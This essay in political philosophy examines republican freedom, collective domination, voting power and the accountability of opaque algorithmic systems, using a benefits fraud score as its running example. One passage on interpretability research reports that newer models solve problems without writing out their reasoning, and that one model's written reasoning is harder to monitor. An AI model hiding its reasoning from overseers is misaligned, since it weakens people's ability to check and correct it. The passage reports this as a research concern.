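Suppose 2 in every 100 adults receive a disability benefit, and parliament makes claimants attend an interview every week to keep it. All voters are affected, since they pay for the benefit or might need it one day. But the claimants are affected in a more specific way, because an official can stop their income if they miss an appointment. The other voters outnumber them by 49 to 1, so a fair vote can leave them with no protection.

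Giving the claimants control of the scheme would reverse the problem. They could abolish the interviews, which might be sensible, but they could also double the payments, and the other 98 in every 100 adults would have to pay for them. Taxpayers are coerced too. A widely used AI model creates the same division, since it affects some people far more than it affects most of its users.

Some supporters of the all-affected principle would give people votes in proportion to their stakes. Torbjörn Tännsjö observes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that this fits best with seeing democracy as a way to add up interests. Angell and Huseby (2020) defend weighting votes decision by decision in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. Each claimant's vote on the interviews would have to count forty-nine times for the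 claimants to match everyone else. That may be fair on this question, but somebody would have to measure the stakes on every question, and a firm with a large contract to run the interviews would claim a large stake too. Weighted votes also conflict with Pettit's demand for an equal share, since people with lighter votes would be exposed to people with heavier ones.

It seems better to divide the decision than to weight the votes. The electorate could set the budget and the conditions for receiving the benefit, while claimants could have a decisive say over how officials check those conditions and a right to challenge individual decisions. There would still be disputes about which body should decide a question. A minister might say that weekly interviews prevent fraud and so belong with the budget, while claimants might say that the interviews concern how officials treat people. An independent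 court could rule on which body should decide without running the scheme itself.

### One vote among a million

Suppose the city has 1,000,001 voters and they decide the question of night flights by simple majority. One resident's vote changes the result only if the other 1,000,000 split exactly evenly. If each of the others independently supports night flights with probability *p*, the chance of this is very close to

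(4*p*(1 − *p*))^m ÷ √(π*m*), where *m* = 500,000.

If everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin, *p* is 0.5, the first part of the expression equals 1, and the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,250. If *p* is 0.51, the first part becomes 0.9996 multiplied by itself 500,000 times, and the chance falls to about 10^−90. It falls so far because the expected count is now 510,000 to 490,000, so a tie would require luck to shift each total by 10,000 votes, twenty times the typical shift of about 500.

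Both figures depend on knowing *p* exactly, which nobody does before an election. If *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 100,000. This estimate is much more realistic than 10^−90, and a chance that size may be a good reason to vote when the issue matters to a million people. But one resident's vote will almost certainly not decide the result, so the resident has nothing like the control Andrea had when her instruction settled what Bob did with her cupboard key.

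Pettit does not claim that it will. He thinks that citizens control the state together, through elections, courts, protests and the threat of resistance, and that each has an equal share in the system as a whole. He separately requires the system to protect each person, which it does when a resident who loses the vote has good reason to see the result as tough luck.

One of Pettit's examples helps show why a power can belong to a group. Holiday-makers on a beach form a human chain to rescue a swimmer, which none of them could do alone. Simpson (2017), a critic of Pettit, points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that if someone on the beach asks whether the group can save the swimmer, the answer is yes, even before the chain exists. The fact that each person's share is tiny therefore doesn't prove that the group lacks power.

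But the chain does not show that each person in it controls the rescue. Simpson imagines a gang that turns on one of its own members. He may have had as much influence on the gang as anyone else, but that does not protect him. Simpson also points out that if control lies in the system, it does not require elections. A state might work out everyone's political preferences from their searches and browsing records, weight them equally and act on the result, knowing that the public would revolt if it did anything else. As Simpson reads Pettit, this would meet all of Pettit's conditions even though nobody had voted.

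Pettit's answer therefore works for the citizens as a body but not fully for the individual. An outvoted resident is safe because of limits on what the rest can do to her, such as rights they cannot easily repeal and courts that will hear her. Her equal share of influence helps keep those limits in place, but with odds like these it cannot replace them.

### Simpson's argument that the people must dominate

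Simpson argues that the gap cannot be closed, because a people strong enough to check its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit divide his argument into ten steps. It can be shortened to these:

1. A person is free only if something other than the power-holder's own will controls every power to interfere in that person's choices.
2. The state has the power to interfere in everyone's choices.
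3. Only the people can control the state.
4. No citizen can do this alone, and the people are not an organised body like a company, so their control consists in the fact that they *could* act together.
5. If that is enough to give the people a power, it is enough to give a power to any group whose members could act together.
6. Around every individual there are groups that could interfere in that person's choices by acting together, whatever the law says.
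7. Nothing controls these groups except their members' self-restraint, which by premise 1 does not count.
8. So other people dominate everyone, all the time.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. To support it, Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower the slave. If one master is hostile and two are kind, the slave depends on each of the kind ones not to join in. If the hostile master becomes kind too, the slave is safer, but only because that master's feelings have changed, and republicans say that a master's feelings are not a check. The slave would still be wise to stay on good terms with all three.

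Simpson gives a more realistic version set in rural India. Within living memory, villagers there have lynched Dalits, whom the caste system treats as "untouchable", for taking water from a shared well. Suppose everyone in one village has sincerely rejected caste, and a Dalit man now draws water without thinking about danger. Only the villagers' convictions stop them from attacking him, so Simpson thinks republicans must say he is unfree.

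Pettit faces a dilemma about whether a group has power when its members could act together but none could change the outcome alone. If it does, our neighbours dominate us, since they could act together against us. If it doesn't, the three kind masters have no power over the slave, since no single master's change of mind would harm him. But then the people also have no power over their government, since no single citizen's change of mind would bring it down, and so the state dominates us.

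Simpson would avoid the problem by giving up premise 1. He thinks freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue, including their willingness not to gang up on anyone. In his view, older republicans such as Machiavelli were right to care so much about civic virtue.

### When a crowd becomes a team

Lovett and Pettit reject premise 5. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could overpower her, and two of them would like to. Neither knows that the other wants to, and they have no obvious time or place to meet. Asking around would be dangerous, because most people would be appalled. Until the two find each other and have a plan, they do not have the power to attack her, although they might come to have it.

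A Black customer walks into a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of the white people tells the customer to leave, the others will back that person up. The white people dominate the customer because they are already able to act together, even if they have never met to agree on this and none of them says anything that day.

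The people can check a government if everyone knows that anyone who protests against an abuse of power will find support. Civic groups that watch the government help create this knowledge, and memories of earlier successful protests show people what to do. Lovett and Pettit allow that this knowledge may be missing where the authorities frighten people or where most citizens have stopped caring. They add that the habits that prepare people to defend a constitution would also lead them to oppose anyone who tried to raise a mob against a neighbour.

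This is convincing about the jogger but less so about the slave with three masters. Lovett and Pettit accept that three men could easily get organised, and that the slave may have good reason to fear them. They say his fear is about a power the masters might soon acquire, and that they do not yet dominate him unless they already have the necessary knowledge and plan. But if the masters could organise so easily, it is hard to believe that the slave becomes freer whenever they have no plan in place.

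Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use a model from game theory to make the distinction more exact. Two people want to stop a third from travelling through their town, and will succeed only if both take part. Success is worth 10 to each of them and taking part costs 3, so each gains 7 if both take part, but someone who takes part alone loses 3. Both will take part if each expects the other to, but if each expects the other to stay at home, both will stay at home, even if success were worth 1,000. In that second situation the pair has no real power over the traveller, because they would not stop him however much they wanted to, whereas a lone bandit able to stop him would do so if he wanted to enough.

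Under the model, the village does not dominate the Dalit man at the well if all the villagers have rejected caste and believe that the others have too. A villager who secretly changed his mind would expect no help, so he would do nothing. But if everyone assumes that villagers will join in enforcing caste, the few at the well today do dominate him, even if they have privately rejected caste and wish him no harm.

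So the Dalit man's freedom depends on what his neighbours believe about one another. This is a plausible account of how mobs form, but it can make freedom fragile. Suppose every villager secretly resents him and wrongly thinks that nobody else does. By this standard he is free until the villagers discover that they agree. Protecting him therefore means looking for whatever would help hostile people find one another, and for laws that would stop them from acting together if they did. Competition law works partly like this, as Ingham and Lovett note. Firms could all raise their prices at once, but a ban on price-fixing keeps them from arranging it.

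A group that can act together may still face adequate constraints, which Ingham and Lovett assess by applying their ignorability test to the group as a whole. Suppose an employee keeps her job only if all twelve partners in a firm vote to retain her. If everyone learned that one particular partner would never vote against her, little would change, because the other eleven still might. If everyone learned the same about all twelve, she could stop flattering them. The partners together therefore dominate her, even though she might safely ignore any one of them.

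### Majorities, and people who stop paying attention

These replies refute the claim that any crowd dominates any individual. They are a weaker answer to the worry about voters who act through the state, because an election gives a majority a known time and place to act together, which the two residents near the park lacked.

Pettit has since added that the people are a team with a limited set of ready-made plans, such as voting, protesting and going to court. He compares them to drivers, who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. In the same way, he says, the people have no plan for picking on one person. But voting is a more flexible plan than driving on the left. A party can promise to take away a minority's citizenship, and its supporters need only vote for the party as usual. Constitutional rights may stop them, but then those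 rights are protecting the minority from the people.

Ingham and Lovett conclude that popular control moves discretion from officials to majorities rather than removing it. Someone has to decide whether to ban gambling, and if officials don't, voters will. They leave open whether a majority's discretion is itself a form of domination, but in their later paper on legislation they argue that it is.

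Kolodny, a critic of Pettit, adds that if the people control the state and want someone harmed, they do not need to act, because they can simply stop restraining the state. Pettit calls this a bad argument. He says that people who have a plan for checking the government need not have one for ceasing to check it, just as drivers who keep to the rules have no joint plan for abandoning them. He is right that a deliberate, coordinated withdrawal would need a plan, but neglect does not. If the police start to harass an unpopular religious group and nobody outside the group protests, all those who stayed silent have stopped checking the state without consulting one another. The state then dominates the group, but only because the public is indifferent.

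Simpson is therefore wrong that republican freedom is impossible, but largely right about civic virtue. Ingham and Lovett's own account of popular control assumes that enough citizens are "virtuous", meaning that they care enough about the rule of law to act if officials break it. Good institutions can make it easier and safer for citizens to act on that concern, but cannot guarantee that a majority will feel it when the officials' victims are people the majority dislikes.

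### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

Kolodny draws a different conclusion in *The Pecking Order* (2023), which Pettit discusses at length. He thinks republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with slavery and caste. If the problem is domination by any will, including the will of a group that might form, he sees no escape from it. But he thinks a society can avoid the evil that matters most to him, which is one person being another's inferior.

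One person can be another's inferior by being under that person's power, having less power over other people, or receiving less regard for no good reason. The inequality matters less if it is brief, narrow or easy to escape. Only a human being can be a superior in this sense, so the state itself cannot be one, but the officials who run it can be unless they meet conditions such as being subject to the same laws as everyone else and answering to the citizens for what they do.

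Kolodny's theory explains why people have fought hard for an equal vote even though one vote in a million gives almost no control, which Pettit's theory has trouble explaining. He argues that when votes are equal, no voter can complain of being made inferior by someone else's greater influence. A resident with a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding the question of night flights has very little power, but nobody else has more, so the resident has no such complaint.

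The same example also shows how little equal influence can guarantee. Kolodny counts votes as equal if they would have the same chance of being decisive when every pattern of other votes is equally likely, as if everyone else tossed a coin. This measure ignores how people actually vote, so the benefit claimants would have equal influence even if they lost every vote on their benefits for fifty years. Kolodny admits that equal influence in this sense is compatible with persistent minorities and with gerrymandered districts, whose boundaries politicians have drawn to their own advantage. He also leaves open whether officials need to give citizens equal influence at all to avoid being their superiors.

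Pettit replies that words such as "master" and "servitude" refer to power, and that a master's subjects have more reason to complain of what he can do to them than of ranking below him. He also objects to the role of attitudes in Kolodny's theory. As Pettit reads it, one person's greater power makes another inferior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits, for example by feeling afraid or grateful. An employee could then end her inferiority by becoming defiant, and would be partly to blame for it if she did not. This is a strong objection if Pettit has the theory right, because her boss could still dismiss her even if defiance won her the respect of her colleagues.

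It does not show that inferiority is unimportant, nor does Pettit say so. He quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that many things are wrong with slavery and caste, so neither side can win the argument by appealing to them. Kolodny accepts that being under an alien power may be objectionable too. The two complaints can call for different remedies. A benefit claimant who has the same vote as the minister, and whom officials treat with respect, has little reason to feel inferior to anyone. But if the minister can still stop her benefit without answering to a court or the public, she also needs a check on the minister's power.

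## Power exercised through a technology nobody fully understands

A minister who stops someone's benefit can usually say why, even if the real reason is a bad one. The claimant has to make the minister give that reason and answer for it. If an office uses a computer program to make the same decision, there may be nobody who can explain it. Both the procedural view and the democratic view assume that people can find out how power over them works, and that assumption is doubtful for some software now in use.

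### Secrecy, complexity and inscrutability

A system is opaque to a person to the extent that they can see its outputs but cannot explain how it produces them. The same program can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another.

Sometimes people don't understand a technology because its owner, who knows how it works or could find out, keeps that secret. Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, recalls that in March 2022, months before he bought Twitter, Elon Musk polled its users on whether its algorithm should be open source. More than a million people voted, and 82.7 per cent said yes. The poll was not binding, and whoever owned the company could decide whether to publish the code.

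In other cases the information is public but too complex for most people to understand. A pension fund might publish forty pages of actuarial formulas that a specialist can check in a day but most pensioners cannot follow.

A system is inscrutable, or opaque in the strict sense, when even its makers, with access to every file, cannot fully explain how it reaches its outputs.

A law can remove secrecy by ordering the owner to disclose what it knows to the public or to an inspector. Where people lack the expertise to understand a system, a law can fund experts to work for them, such as actuaries for pensioners. No law can make a company disclose an explanation it does not have, so a legislature can only keep inscrutable systems out of certain decisions or set conditions on their use. In practice, secrecy, lack of expertise and inscrutability overlap, and owners can exploit this. A company may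 be telling the truth when it says nobody can explain its model, yet still be withholding test results it could release.

### From an income limit to a fraud score

Suppose a benefits office has a published rule that it pays housing benefit to anyone with an income below 1,200 euros a month. To reduce fraud, it replaces the rule with a score from 0 to 1, which software calculates from 300 facts about each applicant, including income. The more an application resembles earlier ones that investigators found fraudulent, the higher the score. The office refuses everyone who scores 0.7 or more and pays everyone else. It therefore refuses a cleaner who earns 1,150 euros a month and scores 0.74.

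| | Knew under the income limit | Knows under the fraud score | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The limit, her income and so the right answer | That the office refused her, and her score if the office reveals it | Which facts raised her score, and what would lower it |
| Official | The same as the claimant, once she proved her income | Her file, her score and the cut-off | Why the score is high, and whether an error in the file caused it |
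| Developer | Had no part in the decision | The training records, the training method, the error rate in tests, and how her score moves if one fact changes | What, in general, the system treats as a sign of fraud |

Under the income limit, the cleaner could show that the official had made a mistake. Now the official may have the authority to overrule the score but has no argument against it.

### Why a trained model has no rule to read off

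A programmer could write the income limit in one line of code, but nobody writes the rule behind the fraud score. The developer starts with a formula that contains, say, two million adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set at random. A computer runs 80,000 old applications through the formula and compares each score with the investigators' finding, recorded as 1 for fraud and 0 for no fraud. It then changes every weight slightly to bring the scores closer to the records, and repeats this many times. A simple version of training adjusts the weights *w* to minimize the sum of (*y* − *f*(*x*, *w*))² over all the old applications, where *x* is an application, *y* is the recorded result and *f*(*x*, *w*) is the score.

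After training, the developer has two million weights that fit the records well. No single weight stands for "has moved house recently", and the effect of moving house depends on the other 299 facts. If the developer published every weight, anyone with a computer could calculate the cleaner's score precisely without learning why it was so high.

Testing gives partial answers. The developer can change a fact in the cleaner's application and run it again. Her score might fall to 0.66 if she had lived longer at her address, and to 0.68 if she had a different employer, but only to 0.71 if both were true. Either change alone would have got her the benefit, but both together would not. Nobody can recover the whole rule by trying every case, because even if each of the 300 facts were a yes or no, there would be 2^300 possible applications, a number with 91 digits.

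The records show whom investigators caught, which also limits what the score can mean. If investigators checked cleaners more often than other people in the past, the records contain more fraudulent cleaners, and honest cleaners will tend to score higher.

The office could instead have bought a short points formula that any official could read, with a tenth of a point for one fact and two tenths for another, though it might have caught less fraud. So when an office uses a system that people cannot understand, it is often because someone chose accuracy over a readable rule.

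### How far the makers can explain their systems

The most detailed evidence comes from companies that build large language models, which learn from text and are far bigger than a model for scoring fraud needs to be. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes research on their inner workings in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. In late 2025 the thread's introduction still included the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

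Researchers can now explain some individual outputs of language models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a way to read part of a model's internal activity as words. The researchers gave Claude the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. They found that an internal pattern linked to "spider" was active before the answer appeared, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped this pattern for the one linked to "ant", the answer changed to 6, which showed that the pattern had helped produce the answer. But such patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Nobody at Anthropic designed them, and the researchers do not know what determines which ones become active.

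In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe another model's internal numbers in ordinary sentences. They used it to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the writer's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. The cleaner would want an explanation like this, which finds the cause of an error and shows how to correct it. However, the method is unreliable in its details. Some descriptions contain false statements about the text the model was reading, and when the researchers edited a description to change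 the rhyme in a poem, the edit worked only about half the time.

These successes took specialist teams much work, and each explains only one behaviour. Two leading laboratories have also moved away from trying to explain everything. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand its models' mechanisms to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

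Lindsey gives a further reason for urgency, which is that an easier source of information about models is getting worse even as methods for looking inside them improve. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which people can check. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

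Some researchers have not given up on full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is still a viable goal and points to progress in finding simple circuits that faithfully reproduce what a network does. That may prove right, but it does not help someone a benefits office turns down this year. A fraud-scoring model should be easier to study than a language model because it is much smaller, but a benefits office has no research team and may have bought the software from a company that does not want to examine it.

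### Developer, office or system

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title phrase for automated systems that give someone power over us by largely determining which information, goods and choices reach us. Under Lazar's rough test for who holds that power, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control.

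The benefits office passes the test if no higher authority controls how it uses the score. It chose the cut-off, and the cleaner would get her money if it raised the cut-off to 0.8. It has this power even though it does not know why she scored 0.74. An office that drew lots would not know in advance whom it would refuse, but it would still have power over every applicant. Ignorance does limit what the office can do on purpose, since on Lovett and Pettit's account a power-holder must know of the power. If the score is unusually high for cleaners and nobody has noticed, the office is treating cleaners badly, but it does not have the power to single them out at will until somebody shows it the figures.

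The developer decided which records to train on, what to count as fraud and when the results were good enough. If it sells the same score to forty offices, each of those decisions affects claimants in all forty. Lazar gives a real example, COMPAS, a program made by the American company Northpointe to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Previously, no individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. The head of Northpointe could influence them by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

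Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the "shapers" of an AI system (its developers and deployers) dominate the "affected" (its direct and indirect users, and society more broadly). Maas gives three reasons: the shapers make the decisions, the black-box character of AI leaves gaps in accountability, and social structures make it hard for the affected to challenge those decisions. Only the second reason concerns opacity, so Maas concludes that making a system more explainable would not be enough. This seems right, because even if the developer could tell the cleaner exactly why she scored 0.74, she would still need somebody who could reverse the refusal.

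But putting developers and deployers in one group can hide from her who is responsible for what. Suppose the contract lets the office change the cut-off but not inspect the training records. Her complaint that 0.7 is too strict should then go to the office, and her complaint that the records are biased against cleaners should go to the developer. If she does not know which complaint she has, the office and the developer can each send her to the other.

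Lazar thinks the system itself might hold power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale that its designers and deployers cannot effectively control. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. The fraud score is not such a case, because its weights stay fixed once training ends and the office can switch it off.

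Exercising power is also different from dominating. On the standard republican view, only agents can dominate, and agents must be able to act intentionally on their beliefs and desires. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue from this view that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own, needs no official's discretion and does not get hungry or proud (summarised in Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*). But in their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, or the algorithm may "simply transmit the will of its creators".

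This argument depends mostly on the condition. The fraud score stops the clerk at the counter from refusing people on a whim, which is a gain for anyone the clerk disliked. But the discretion has moved to the people who choose the records and the cut-off, whom the cleaner will never meet.

### When software manages the workers

In some warehouses and delivery firms, software assigns the work. It also generates its own efficiency standards and cuts the hours of workers who fall short, or dismisses them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this case from the economist Yanis Varoufakis, who calls such programs "algo-bosses". The encyclopedia notes that the workers typically have no way to contest the software's decisions, and suggests that they may be subject to mastery even though they have no master.

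Defenders of the standard view would answer that the firm dominates the workers through the software. The philosopher Rafeeq Hasan calls this the facilitation view, because it holds that systems and structures can help agents dominate but cannot dominate anyone themselves. It fits the warehouse well. Nobody could reprogram the automatons in Blunt's story about apartheid, but the firm installed this software and can remove it, so a decision that a manager attributes to the computer is still the firm's choice.

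The structural alternative starts from workers who do not yet have a job. Nineteenth-century labour republicans argued that people without land or tools had to work for a boss to earn a living. No particular employer has power over them before they sign a contract, but they are not free to refuse every employer. Similarly, if every warehouse in a region runs the same software, a worker who resigns will soon be working under it again, and a firm that stopped using it might lose contracts to its competitors.

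In a 2023 article, now part of the dissertation, Hoeksema argues for adding this structural approach to the standard one when judging digital platforms. The standard approach fits Musk's purchase of Twitter, which let one owner impose his will on users and staff. Hoeksema also observes that people often cannot avoid the infrastructure of a few large companies and still take a meaningful part in contemporary life. A kinder owner for one platform would not change this dependence.

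The standard view is more useful for deciding who should answer to whom, because a court or a vote has to bind somebody. The structural view explains why binding one firm may not be enough. A rule that made a single warehouse switch off its software would do little for workers who could find jobs only at other warehouses that still used it, so the rule would have to cover the whole industry.

### Why good results do not settle the matter

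If the fraud score stops more fraud than the officials did and refuses fewer honest people, the office might say that nobody has grounds for complaint, whether or not anyone understands the score.

Lazar argues that we must ask *what* power is for, *how* its holders exercise it and *who* they are. Good results answer only the first question, because one person's power over another raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination even when it turns out well. Good results may outweigh these objections without removing them. When Google and Apple built a system for tracing contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic, they chose a design that gave more weight to privacy and less to helping public health officials. Lazar objects that the companies had no right to make that decision, and leaves aside whether they struck the right balance.

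Setting the cut-off for the fraud score involves a similar choice. Suppose that, among 10,000 applicants, a cut-off of 0.8 would stop 600 fraudulent claims and refuse 100 honest people, while a cut-off of 0.7 would stop 900 and refuse 300. By choosing 0.7, the office accepts 200 more wrongful refusals to stop 300 more fraudulent claims. Data cannot show whether that is worth it, and 0.7 may have been the developer's default setting.

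For a single decision, most claimants may prefer a correct result to an explanation, and Lazar accepts that not every use of AI to exercise power has to meet demanding procedural standards. But a good record does not show that anything keeps the results good, which was also the problem with the kindly slave-owner. Opacity also makes the record harder to trust. The office learns that it refused an honest person only if someone looks into the refusal, and claimants who do not know why they lost have little on which to base an appeal.

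### Common knowledge and informed direction

On the procedural view, it counts in the office's favour that it follows a published rule, under which a score of 0.7 or more means refusal, and that the official at the counter has no discretion. But the developer can retrain the model over a weekend, and on Monday the office will refuse different people under the same rule. Although the threshold is public, nobody knows what it requires of an applicant. Under the income limit, the cleaner's colleagues could see that someone on 1,150 euros had a right to the money, and they could back her. Now they cannot tell whether the office has made a mistake. Disclosure would restore this common knowledge if secrecy were the only obstacle. But an inscrutable system has no readable rule to disclose, so public rules would have to constrain the people who build and use it in some other way.

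The democratic view requires the people subject to a power to give it a direction they accept, so they need to know roughly what their instructions will do. Suppose claimants win seats on the board that oversees the score, and they tell the office to stop penalising people who move house often. The developer deletes address history from the inputs and retrains the model. The new model gets much the same information from changes of doctor and bank branch, so frequent movers are refused almost as often as before. The board had influence, because the office did what it asked, but it did not control the result. It will believe that it did unless someone compares the refusals before and after the change.

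## How public rules can constrain an opaque system

On the procedural view, an official's discretion is a gap in the rules, and software can close it by making the decision instead of the official. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that republicans should therefore welcome automation, by which they mean any system that replaces human discretion in applying the law, from a camera that fines drivers at red lights to a program that learns to detect tax evasion.

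### The case for taking officials out

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To dominate someone is to have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere intentionally in that person's choices, so only an agent with a will can do it.
2. Laws reduce domination by controlling what officials may do.
3. Laws cannot apply themselves, so someone has to decide which law fits a case and what it requires.
4. Where officials have this discretion, people are still subject to their will.
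5. An automated system can apply rules without discretion and has no will of its own.
6. So replacing officials with such systems reduces domination, as long as the systems do not simply carry out the will of the people who made them.

Pettit would reject step 4. He accepts discretion if people can contest the decisions, have good reason to trust the officials and share equally in controlling the laws, and if those laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply with the example of a law that meets all these conditions and lets police officers search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". The phrase is vague, so whoever hears a complaint will often defer to the officer, and the person stopped still depends on the officer's decision. They add that Pettit cannot excuse such discretion as unavoidable if a machine could do the job without it.

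That reply works better against some kinds of discretion than others. A camera can record whether a car crossed the line on red, but a program used to decide whether a bookkeeper was negligent can only apply people's earlier judgements about negligence to new cases.

Automation, where it is possible, does help claimants. They have no reason to flatter a program, and its decisions don't depend on an official's mood. Sparks and Jayaram also take seriously the objection in step 6, that automated systems may just be tools of whoever installs them. They reply that even then, a general decision made in advance is better than a fresh decision about each person. They quote Lovett, who says that people living under public rules "can now at least know exactly where they stand". To reduce domination further, they want the people's representatives to adopt the system, citizens to be able to contest its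 decisions, and its designers to include only factors that everyone can accept.

An appeal to a human official brings back some discretion, and Sparks and Jayaram suggest that this may be a reason to automate appeals too. That would be a mistake if the second program were trained on the same records as the first, because it would tend to repeat the same errors.

### Red lights and learned scores

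The argument works well for red-light cameras. Every driver knows the rule and knows that other drivers know it, the photograph shows whether the light was red, and the mayor gets the same fine as anyone else.

It works much less well for the fraud score at the benefits office, which moves discretion from the clerk to the developer and the office's managers. Sparks and Jayaram are right that this power is less personal than a clerk's, because a developer who has never met the cleaner can hardly hold a grudge against her. But a careless choice of records can harm every claimant in the country, not just the people who come to one spiteful clerk's counter.

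Claimants also do not get the benefit Lovett described. They do not know where they stand, because nobody can tell them what would keep their score below 0.7. Sparks and Jayaram say automation would let people anticipate decisions if the system were "sufficiently transparent", and an inscrutable score does not meet that condition.

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) explains why publicity comes more easily to laws than to software. A law works mainly because people choose to obey it, so a government has to tell them what it requires. Lazar calls publicity an "accidental virtue" of law, a moral benefit that follows from this practical need. A benefits office using software can refuse applications without telling anyone the criteria, and may prefer to keep them secret in case fraudsters adapt.

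Another accidental virtue of law is that people can break it openly and invite others to join them. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose designers have made theft and assault impossible. Because nobody can disobey, the designers don't need to announce their rules or persuade anyone to follow them. They could make public protest impossible too. Real systems don't prevent disobedience so completely, but the example shows that people's good behaviour inside a system is no evidence that they accept its rules or even know them.

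Lazar concludes that we should ask what purposes legal procedure served and then achieve them by other means. People subject to a power should be able to help write its standards, see how the power-holder applies them, expect consistency, hold someone to account and, as a last resort, resist. With software, lawmakers have to build these protections deliberately, and somebody has to pay for them.

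### What drug trials establish without an explanation

Public rules can do much to constrain software even if nobody can explain how it works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Regulators can approve such a drug because trials compare patients who take it with similar patients who do not. Without understanding how the drug works, an inspector can also enforce rules about who may prescribe it, for which illness and at what dose, what the manufacturer must report, and who pays if it causes harm.

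The procedural view's greatest strength is that public rules can constrain an opaque system, because Lovett's definition does not require anyone to understand every tool that power-holders use. A legislature that cannot understand how the fraud score works can still tell the benefits office what to put into it, what to use it for, how often it may be wrong, how claimants can appeal and who pays for mistakes.

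### Rules for the benefits office

Rules on inputs are the easiest to inspect. Parliament could forbid the developer to use certain facts, such as nationality. It could require training records to come from random checks, so that past suspicion of cleaners does not become evidence against them. It could also let each claimant see and correct the 300 facts in her file. The European Union's AI Act has such a rule. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers who train high-risk systems on data must use training, validation and testing data that meet set quality criteria. They may also process specially protected data, under strict conditions, where they need it to find and correct bias. That exception is sensible, because a developer with no information about ethnicity will struggle to find out whether the score disadvantages a minority.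 But input rules are weak on their own, since other facts may carry much the same information as a forbidden one.

Rules on permitted uses limit how much depends on the score. The office might be allowed to use it to choose which files an investigator reads, but not to refuse anyone. With a high score, the cleaner would then face an interview and perhaps a delay, but she would not lose her rent money because of the score alone. This is probably the most valuable rule, provided that the investigator examines the file independently. An investigator with forty files to clear in a day may simply confirm the score. Inspectors should therefore compare how often investigators overrule the score with how often a careful second check finds it wrong.

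A tribunal can decide an appeal without using the score. It would return to the old readable rule and ask whether the cleaner earns less than 1,200 euros a month and whether she told the truth on her form. The office would have to prove fraud with evidence other than the score, and keep paying her until it did. This works because whether she committed fraud is a question of fact, which a tribunal can investigate by ordinary means. It is much harder where the score is the only standard, as when a program ranks applicants for a scarce flat by their "suitability".

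Liability rules give the office a reason to care about errors. They also help with a worry Sparks and Jayaram raise about their own proposal. People can blame a clerk to his face, but a distant designer can say, sometimes truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen the result. A law can make the office pay for every wrongful refusal without settling whom to blame. The payments have to be large enough to affect the office's decisions. Suppose the office owes 500 euros for each wrongful refusal and makes 900 of them. If only one in ten of those claimants appeals, it pays 45,000 euros. If the score also stops 4,000 fraudulent claims worth 5,000 euros each, the office saves 20 million euros and can treat the compensation as a minor expense.

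### Two wrongful refusals in every hundred

Suppose parliament also forbids the office to refuse more than 2 per cent of honest claimants, a limit on what statisticians call the false-positive rate. If 50,000 people apply in a year and 45,000 of them are honest, the office may wrongly refuse at most 900. The old cut-off of 0.7 would have wrongly refused 1,500 honest people, so the office raises it to 0.73. It still refuses the cleaner, because her score is 0.74.

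At the new cut-off the office refuses 4,900 people, of whom 4,000 made fraudulent claims and 900, or 18 per cent, are honest. An official who hears that the system has a 2 per cent error rate may wrongly assume that anyone it flags is almost certainly a fraudster. If fraud became half as common and the score stayed equally good at telling the two groups apart, the honest share of those refused would rise to 32 per cent, and the office would still be within the limit.

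The cleaner cannot learn from these figures why she lost. She knows she is honest, but not whether a typing error in her file or the way the model treats people like her put her over the cut-off. The limit gives her no way to prove her case, and her refusal would count as one of the 900 that the law allows.

An overall limit also lets errors fall much more heavily on one group. Suppose 2,000 of the honest claimants are cleaners, and the office refuses 300 of them (15 per cent) and 600 of the other 43,000 (about 1.4 per cent). It has still met the overall limit of 2 per cent. Parliament could set a separate limit for each occupation, but small groups are hard to check. If inspectors examined 100 honest cleaners, they would find four or more wrongful refusals about one time in seven even if the true rate were 2 per cent.

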